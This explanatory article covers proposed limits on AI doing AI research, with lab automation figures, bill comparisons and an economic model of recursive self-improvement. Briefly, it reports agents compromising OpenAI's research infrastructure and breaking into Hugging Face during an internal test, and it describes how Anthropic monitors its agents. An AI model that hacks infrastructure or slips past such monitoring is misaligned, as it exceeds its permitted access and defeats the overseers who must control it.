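# Restricting AI systems from AI research, development and production: the reasons and the economic costs

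## What AI systems do in the making of AI

Automated AI research is work that AI systems do to build better AI systems, from writing code to choosing experiments. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote their own code until 2023 and still wrote nearly all of it for about two years after that, with chatbots helping on parts of the job such as short snippets. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were writing most of the new code at several leading AI companies (usually called labs) and running a growing share of the experiments. Some scientists, legislators and campaigners want to limit or forbid this role, chiefly because they fear AI will advance too fast for people to control. Opponents answer that limits would delay useful technology and might only give the lead to whoever ignores them.

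### From an idea to a running model

Research, development and production are different activities, and a rule could cover one without covering the others. Research is the search for better methods. Development turns those methods into a finished model, which takes code, data, a long training run and testing. Production is making and running the hardware that models need.

All of them depend on compute, meaning computing work or capacity. A lab divides its compute among training, experiments and inference (running a finished model), and engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Labs also spend much of their money on compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a digest from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

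Work on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, starts with research ideas, such as a change to the training method that would produce the same ability with less compute. Researchers measure such improvements by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A method that halves the compute doubles the efficiency. People still choose which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts, by type of work, the output of the coding agents used by the company's researchers. These agents are programs, built on language models, that can write and run code, read the result and continue for hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output.

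Anthropic has tried to measure the remaining gap between people and models in this kind of judgement. Its staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see the whole session, judged whether the model or the human had the better suggestion. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Choosing moments where the human had gone wrong favoured the models, so the more informative result is probably the one from 127 other moments, where the human had made a strong move and the models won only about 20% of the time.

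Agents can already do much more when they are given a problem and a way of scoring it. In an April 2026 project, Anthropic studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

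To produce code, an engineer now typically describes a goal to an AI system and reviews the code it writes. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change before it joins the shared codebase. Human review has become a bottleneck there, which means it limits total output no matter how much the other inputs grow.

Researchers then try the idea on a small scale, because a full training run costs too much to spend on an untested idea. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speedup, since it depends on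 how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Someone still has to decide which experiments are worth the compute and which results to believe.

Models learn from enormous quantities of text, code and worked problems. Claude now generates and processes some of this training data, according to an Anthropic stock-market filing described in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Deciding what the data should teach is part of setting research priorities, which OpenAI says its people still do.

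During a large training run, many chips work together to adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers improve. AI agents help monitor the run and fix problems. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the work would have taken two to three days without Claude. Humans decide whether to start, enlarge or stop a run. For example, after agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

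AI models are tested both before and after release. People decide whether to release a model, but machines gather and sift most of the evidence for that decision. Claude takes part in automated evaluations and safety audits of new models, and software does most of the monitoring of agents at work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An online monitor checked all of their actions before execution and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

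The last area is chips and data centres. Inside a lab, agents can help keep large clusters of chips working and keep the finished model available to customers. There is little public evidence on AI's role in designing and manufacturing the chips. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the policy institute RAND, found no systematic reporting on the share of work that AI does, anywhere from the labs to the leading hardware vendors. People still decide what to build, where to build it, and whose money to use.

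### The laboratories' own figures

The best-known figures are for the share of code that AI writes. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and it excludes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's code and the remaining lines include machine-generated files that no person typed. Google has put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75%, but that figure covers the whole company, including its software for search and phones.

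Anthropic's filing gives a newer but looser figure of more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes. Part of the rise from 80% to 90% may therefore come from a change of unit. The filing also does not give the share of generated code that reaches production unedited. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics, and a high figure helps it advertise the coding agent it sells.

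None of this measures uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises a person's or a team's output or speed. Suppose an engineer spends a third of the day typing code and hands all of it to AI. AI then writes 100% of the code, but the engineer gets through at most one and a half times as much work. Lines of code per engineer don't measure uplift either. Anthropic reported eight times the 2024 volume for the second quarter of 2026 and called that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Its filing gives a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter.

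A second Anthropic measure is meant to cover research as well as code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, which in June 2026 broke the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks under six headings (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and proposed rating their automation from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Level 5 needs little or no human involvement. Anthropic applied the scale to itself and found that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

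By definition, a person supervised all of the work counted in the 26%, so the figure does not measure work done without people. It is also imprecise. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which show what people wrote about their work and may not match how the work went. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to be explained by noise in the ratings, but I would not treat 26% as accurate to the percentage point.

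On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that follows people's instructions on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher a few days. The supporting data are more modest than the title suggests. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which agents succeeded needed at least one human intervention, and another AI system did the grading. OpenAI also counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

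Anthropic's equivalent figure shows that such hours are hard to interpret. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents that Anthropic's employees direct were working six hours for every human hour by August 2026, but agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the six hours include the waiting, the agents were active for about 1.2 of them.

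Outside checks are few. The closest look so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. After eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR concluded that human researchers remain in control and that most of the acceleration comes from their use of AI as an assistant, though it saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In November 2026, Epoch AI ran a smaller test, giving six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office. None met its standard for employees.

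Sarma and colleagues describe a similar limit, finding that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. This finding may not cover every system, since the labs keep unreleased models and choose what to publish. No one systematically reports how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI, or how many improvements trace back to an AI system's idea. Those two figures would be better measures of automated research than any count of code.

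### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual tasks could design an even better machine, because designing machines is an intellectual task. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

The modern name for the idea is recursive self-improvement, or RSI: AI systems contribute to the making of more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. Beyond that core, usage splits. Two METR researchers who surveyed it in a METR note found at least these meanings:

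- Any feedback at all from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk use the term this way.
- Feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the growth rate itself keeps rising. This is the usage of Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher.
- Full autonomy, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark adopt this meaning in *When AI builds itself*.

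The debugging episode at Anthropic counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI) under the loosest definition, because a Claude model sped up the training of other models. A ban based on that definition would have barred Claude from working on the crashed jobs and on most of Anthropic's code. The episode does not count under the strictest definition, because an engineer set the task. If Sarma and colleagues are right, a ban based on that definition would change nothing at any lab today. The middle definition depends on whether all such contributions together keep pushing the growth rate up, which nobody could tell from one repair. A ban based on it would therefore forbid an outcome that no single engineer could see she was causing.

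The labs also use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) inconsistently. In May 2026 Anthropic reported signs of AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called RSI. In June Anthropic reserved the term for full autonomy and wrote "We are not there yet". Business Standard's account of the later filing uses the term loosely again, for AI systems that merely contribute to more advanced versions of themselves. OpenAI has written of "early signs" of RSI in today's systems (quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*). The METR researchers gave up on RSI as a technical term and ask instead whether feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing.

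Some scientists doubt that the strict version, full autonomy, will ever arrive. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science for *Could AI ever build itself?* that the idea of AI systems generating ever better ones by themselves is "nonsense", since a system would also have to improve its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. His objection doesn't apply to the looser kinds of feedback, which are already under way. The same article describes a proposal by scientists in China for a five-level scale of self-improvement, on which people hand over responsibility gradually. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, concluded that there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans. It could then be hard to tell when a law that depends on full autonomy applies.

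## The kinds of limit that have been proposed

The mildest proposals only require labs to tell the government what their AI systems are doing. Some are partial limits, which let AI systems take part under conditions such as human approval. Others come close to a full ban, which would keep AI systems out of AI research, development or production altogether. Most proposals would apply well before AI systems reach full autonomy. None of the bills described here has become law.

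### Disclosure

In the summer of 2026, US Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would require monitoring but not forbid anything. Under the bill, as Whitesides's office describes it in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would track how well AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. Federal tests before a model's release would have to measure that ability directly. Evaluators could request a lab's internal figures, including its estimates of how much work AI completes without human review.

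Sarma and colleagues found that figures of that kind were missing. The power is weak, though. It is part of the testing agreements that labs make with the government, evaluators can only make requests, and the sponsors announced no penalty for a lab that refuses. The sponsors presented the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

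Two other bipartisan bills are related but would not limit automated research. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would apply to systems whose training computing cost more than $100 million and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company could owe up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules, and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order. In late November the bill was still in committee.

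The kill-switch bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it would not cover a model that a lab kept for its own research, however much of the lab's work it did. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model.

### Approval, autonomy and quotas

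Proposals to require human approval go back at least to March 2024, when Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. One of the red lines in their joint statement rules out AI systems that copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help. This red line also covers AI systems creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The statement sets no compute threshold, end date or penalty, and is not binding.

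The effect of a rule requiring human approval depends on what the person has to approve. Suppose an engineer asks an agent in the evening to make a training program run faster, and by morning the agent has tried 500 changes. If she must approve every change and spends two minutes on each, she needs almost 17 hours. If she only has to approve the original request, the rule changes nothing, since she made the request herself. A workable rule would have to require approval at some point in between, such as when a change enters the shared codebase or when a new training run starts.

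A cap on autonomy would instead limit how much an agent may do before a person steps in. Such a cap could use Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, and its effect would depend heavily on the level chosen. By Anthropic's own ratings for August 2026, a rule against level 5 would have stopped none of the company's research work, while a rule against level 4 and above would have stopped 26%. A legislator using the scale would also need someone other than the lab to do the rating.

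*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit building or using AI systems that improve other AI systems "at machine speed". This is one of several measures meant to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from being built for 20 years. The phrase distinguishes a tool that helps an engineer at her own pace from an agent that runs experiments faster than anyone can follow. It leaves many cases in between unclear, such as an agent that works quickly and then waits for a person. Anthropic's agents, for example, spend most of their session time waiting.

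A quota of compute would be easier to state. A lab might, for example, have to keep AI-run experiments below 10% of its experimental compute. Such quotas appear to be only an idea so far. Existing proposals that count compute use it to decide which models a rule covers, which is a poor way to limit research. Ten thousand experiments of 10²¹ operations each add up to 10²⁵ operations, as much as a very large training run, but each one could be too small for the rule to cover.

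### Bans until safeguards exist

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, announced the Human Control Over AI Act on 28 September 2026. According to CNBC's account of a summary he had shared, relayed in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity, so it would eventually become a licensing system.

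The agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab. Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Khanna also wants a treaty with China that bans the same technology.

Khanna has apparently not introduced the bill yet, and no statutory definition of self-improvement is public. He came closest to defining it on television, where he described the target as AI that human beings no longer train, "AI that can train itself". IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that he also said nobody can build it yet. On that description, his ban would cover only future work and stop nothing that labs do today.

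The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, went much further in a 2025 draft international agreement. Countries that joined would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations until development could safely resume. Under Article VIII, they would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as research on more efficient training methods. The article applies whether a person or an AI system does the research. This avoids the need to measure autonomy, but it also forbids human scientists to work on the same questions. No government has adopted the draft.

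The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, contains a temporary pause and a permanent ban. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach it in 29 days.

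During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning means training a finished model further), and labs could not deploy unreleased covered systems. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

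Like MIRI's draft, the pause would apply to human researchers as well as AI ones. It would bar a team from training a covered model even if people wrote all the code, but it would let many AI agents keep running small experiments on models below the threshold. If the aim is to limit automated AI research, the pause is both too broad and too narrow. Sanders and Casar's bill covers the small experiments in a separate clause in its permanent part.

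### A permanent ban

That part would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, a term the sponsors have described in more than one way. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from early September, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says the system must exceed human performance across most domains. A system that only equalled people at a broad range of tasks would meet only the earlier description. Both versions also cover systems capable enough to disempower humanity.

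The bill's most important clause for automated research would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence. Deployment includes use inside the company. The first trait, as quoted by the libertarian magazine Reason, is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

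The penalties are far heavier than those in any of the other bills. A person who recklessly broke certain provisions could face a fine and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces the company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

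Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September and appear to have introduced it about three weeks later. The Standard dates the Senate bill, S. 5493, to 23 September and the House bill, H.R. 10538, to 24 September. MeriTalk gives 3 September as the date of introduction, but Roll Call still described the proposal as unnumbered on 23 September. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

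Some employees of the companies that the bill would restrict support it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because he said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted something "more measured". Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" in a 2026 ITIF statement. He argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families.

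The push for a permanent ban includes bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of November 2026 and will take control in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Those majorities are well short of the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto, which is 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. President Trump has said he wants to encourage superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects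 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in AI rules in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the old Congress ends in early January.

### Six hard cases

The proposed definitions can be hard to apply to actual lab work. The table applies four of the proposals to six ways of using AI. The entries are interpretations of short phrases, and no court or regulator has ruled on any of them. Khanna's column is based on his description of his bill on television, because no text of the bill is public.

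| Use of AI | Beijing red line | *A Narrow Path* | Khanna's description | Precursor clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the model |
| Agent tuning a training program overnight | Depends on what a person approves | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| AI-generated training data | Depends on what a person approves | Probably forbidden | Unclear | Depends on the model |
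| AI grader used in training | Depends on what a person approves | Probably forbidden | Unclear | Depends on the model |
| Agent improving chip software | Probably allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| AI used only for safety research | Depends on what a person approves | Depends on the result | Probably allowed | Depends on the model |

The precursor clause restricts what a model can do. It could therefore affect code completion, in which a model suggests the next few lines while an engineer types, even though this looks harmless under any rule about use. A small model that can only finish lines of code could not automate research. But many coding products run on general models that can also write whole programs and carry out experiments. If such a model had the forbidden capacity, a lab could not even possess it, and neither could a bank that used it to maintain its payment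 software.

Most supporters of limits have the overnight agent in mind, but Khanna's description probably doesn't cover it. An engineer chose the goal and can throw the result away in the morning, so people are still training the AI in the ordinary sense. To cover this case, his bill would need a definition that includes AI systems doing part of the training work under human direction. He could then no longer say that the forbidden technology does not exist.

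Khanna's ban would also be hard to apply to AI graders and training data written by AI. When labs train a model by trial and reward, they often use a second model to score the answers, and the training program adjusts the first model towards higher scores. People choose the grader and write its instructions, but no one looks at most of the scores. You could fairly say that an AI system is training the model, or that people are training it with an automated tool. If a court preferred the first description, the ban would cover this common practice. Training data written by AI raises the same question, since people may choose the topics but never read most of the text.

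Chip software is further from the model itself. An agent might rewrite the low-level programs that chips use to multiply large tables of numbers, which would speed up weather forecasting as well as AI training. The agent has not improved itself or created a new AI system, so the Beijing red line probably does not apply. Yet doubling the training a lab can do on the same chips helps it as much as a training method that halves the compute needed. A rule covering this work would also restrict some ordinary software engineering, but exempting it would leave labs a major way to speed up AI development.

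A strict rule could most easily defeat its own purpose when applied to safety research. In the Anthropic project of April 2026, agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. This counts as safety research because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, but a method that gets better performance out of a strong model also makes the model more useful. A lab could therefore describe the same experiment as work on safety or on capabilities. An exemption based on purpose would be easy to abuse, but a rule without one would stop work that makes AI safer. The one-page summary of the Sanders–Casar bill contains no such exemption.

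A rule against using a model for AI research doesn't affect the model's other users, but enforcing it requires knowing what happens inside the lab. A rule about what a model can do is easier to check, because officials can test the model before release, but it keeps the model from everyone, including people who never do AI research. Whitesides and Harrigan's bill can use a loose definition because the worst result of a mistake is a misleading statistic. A bill with prison terms needs a more precise one, so that people can tell in advance whether they would be breaking the law.

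### Does the superintelligence bill cover systems already in use?

Del Schlangen argued in Reason on 19 November 2026 that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw AI that frontier labs are developing today. He points out that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, so what the bill prohibits depends on the precursor clause. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, those models have the first forbidden trait. Schlangen allows that people could argue over whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research, but the clause also covers a system that automates research at any speed.

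He also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so an engineer could go to prison without intending to break the rule. This makes the vague wording a bigger problem, because an engineer might know that her model writes training code well but be unable to tell whether a court would call that a capacity to automate AI research.

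The objection is strong, but it depends on whether a system must be able to automate all of AI research and development or only part of it. No publicly known system can automate the whole process, since people still set the research agenda, but every leading coding agent can probably automate part of it. The line that Schlangen quotes from the press release favours the broader reading, in which part is enough. In the same release, however, Casar describes the capability to be halted as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", which sounds more like full replacement.

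Sanders and Casar do not seem to have answered the objection directly. Casar said at the launch that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expect some systems to be changed rather than destroyed. A company still could not tell from this whether the coding agent it sells today would be legal. The simplest fix would be to define "automate" by how much work a system can complete without human direction, and to state whether general models already on the market are exempt.

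Casar may soon have a chance to do that. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republican votes. When asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. If he copies that act's precursor clause into the shorter bill, it will have the same problem, which will be more noticeable because the bill has fewer other provisions.

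## How a limit acts on the speed of AI progress

A ban on recursive self-improvement, such as the one in Casar's proposed "skinny bill", would slow AI progress by breaking the feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that leads to better AI systems. With the loop running, each new model could arrive before anyone had finished checking the last one. How much a ban would slow progress depends on how strong the loop is.

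In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out the conditions under which the loop would keep accelerating by itself, and made a first rough estimate of how close AI is to meeting them. They expect a sudden acceleration to do harm that the same progress would not do if it came slowly. Labs would have less time to develop safeguards, for example, and a small technical lead could become a large gap in power between firms or countries.

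### From better algorithms to more of them

They start from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, which describes how a stock of ideas grows, and apply it to algorithmic efficiency. In a common form of the model, the number of new improvements depends on the amount of research labour (L) and on the efficiency that researchers have already reached (A):

improvements per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

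Each exponent is an elasticity: the percentage rise in yearly improvements when its input rises by 1% and the other input stays the same. Past discoveries can make new ones easier, by giving researchers better tools, or harder, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The exponent on A measures the net effect.

Suppose that exponent is 0.5, and efficiency has risen fourfold while the number of researchers stayed the same. Improvements now arrive twice as fast, since the square root of four is two. But they add to a stock four times as large, so the growth rate has halved. The growth rate rises by itself only if the exponent is above 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found exponents well below 1, so steady progress has needed more and more research.

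AI adds a second route. Higher algorithmic efficiency gives a lab a more capable model for the same training compute, and that model helps find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. They calculate its strength by multiplying the elasticities along it. If 1% more efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up improvements by 0.3%, the loop has a strength of 0.6. Adding the 0.5 from the direct route gives 1.1. Any total above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising even if labs stop adding people and compute.

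AI progress can accelerate in a self-sustaining way while people are still involved, as long as their part of the work does not hold up the rest. A law that applies only when AI needs no people at all, as Khanna's description of his bill suggests, could therefore start to apply after the acceleration had begun. Even full automation would not guarantee acceleration, because ideas could get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

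### The 15% threshold

Labs do not publish the figures needed to measure the loop directly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort, and rearrange the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

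When algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. By one estimate, efficiency triples every year. The staff and chips of the leading labs have also grown roughly threefold a year, so on these figures the return is about 1.

The paper measures capability, the last term, with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, doubling the training compute adds about 4.5 points. This corresponds to an elasticity of about 6.5 if every point counts as the same proportional gain in capability. The paper assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency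 adds the same number of points, since either change doubles the effective compute of a training run.

With a return of 1 and a last term of 6.5, the product is above 1 when the middle term is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

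The actual gain was probably smaller than 15% per point. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, its staff reported a fourfold uplift. Studies had found no clear uplift when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, so Cunningham and colleagues spread the whole fourfold gain over the 16 points between that model and Opus 4.8. That works out to about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that AI progress was not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, but that the loop was probably getting stronger.

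They attach heavy caveats to this result. They have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even an accurate figure for people's work would overstate the gain in research as a whole, because research also needs compute. On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest point could have added more than the first. In a separate note, two of them, who work at METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The two inputs also don't match, since the survey came out with Mythos Preview and the 16 points lead up to Opus 4.8.

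### What a ban would remove

A full ban sets the middle term to zero. People would still find better algorithms, and models would still become more capable, but those models would no longer speed up the search for new algorithms.

The effect on growth follows from a short calculation, which is this reference's own illustration and does not appear in the paper. It assumes that training compute is fixed, outside inputs such as staff grow steadily, and the elasticities stay constant. G is the product of the three terms.

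1. Outside inputs make research effort grow at a rate h. With a return to research of r, they alone would make algorithmic efficiency grow at r × h.
2. If efficiency actually grows at a rate g, models become more capable and add to research effort. This contributes a further G × g.
3. In the long run, then, g = r × h + G × g, which gives g = r × h / (1 − G).

Under a ban, G is zero and growth is r × h. The loop therefore multiplies long-run growth by 1/(1 − G), and a ban removes a fraction G of that growth. A gain of 9% per point gives a G of about 0.56 and a multiplier of about 2.3. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year with the loop running, a ban would slow its growth to about 62% a year, and a tenfold improvement would take 4.8 years instead of 2.1.

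Growth in the first years could be quite different from growth in the long run. If the fourfold figure were right, a ban that took away the AI tools researchers already have would immediately cut research effort to a quarter. If improvements arrive in proportion to effort, growth would also fall to a quarter of its old rate, then recover to about 44% of that rate over several years. Under a milder rule that let labs keep today's AI tools but not use newer ones, growth would start at its old rate and gradually fall to the same 44%.

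Small errors can change the figure of 2.3 a great deal because G is close to 1. The table shows the multiplier for different values of the uplift over 16 points and of the return to research.

| Uplift over 16 points | Return of 0.5 | Return of 1 | Return of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Fourfold | 1.4 | 2.3 | Self-sustaining acceleration |
| Eightfold | 1.7 | 6.4 | Self-sustaining acceleration |

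All of these returns are plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency, across all stages of training, improves tenfold a year. If research effort tripled each year, the return would be about 2, and a fourfold uplift would be enough to pass the threshold. But research effort may have grown much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew ninefold a year while efficiency tripled, the return would be 0.5 and a ban would remove only 28% of growth.

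### Reasons to think the loop is weak or temporary

Compute is the most obvious bottleneck. A lab usually has to run an experiment to find out whether a new training method works, so even a million AI researchers with good ideas would have to wait for chips. Epoch AI estimates that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went largely to experiments. If AI researchers cannot do much without more experiments, each additional researcher adds less than the one before.

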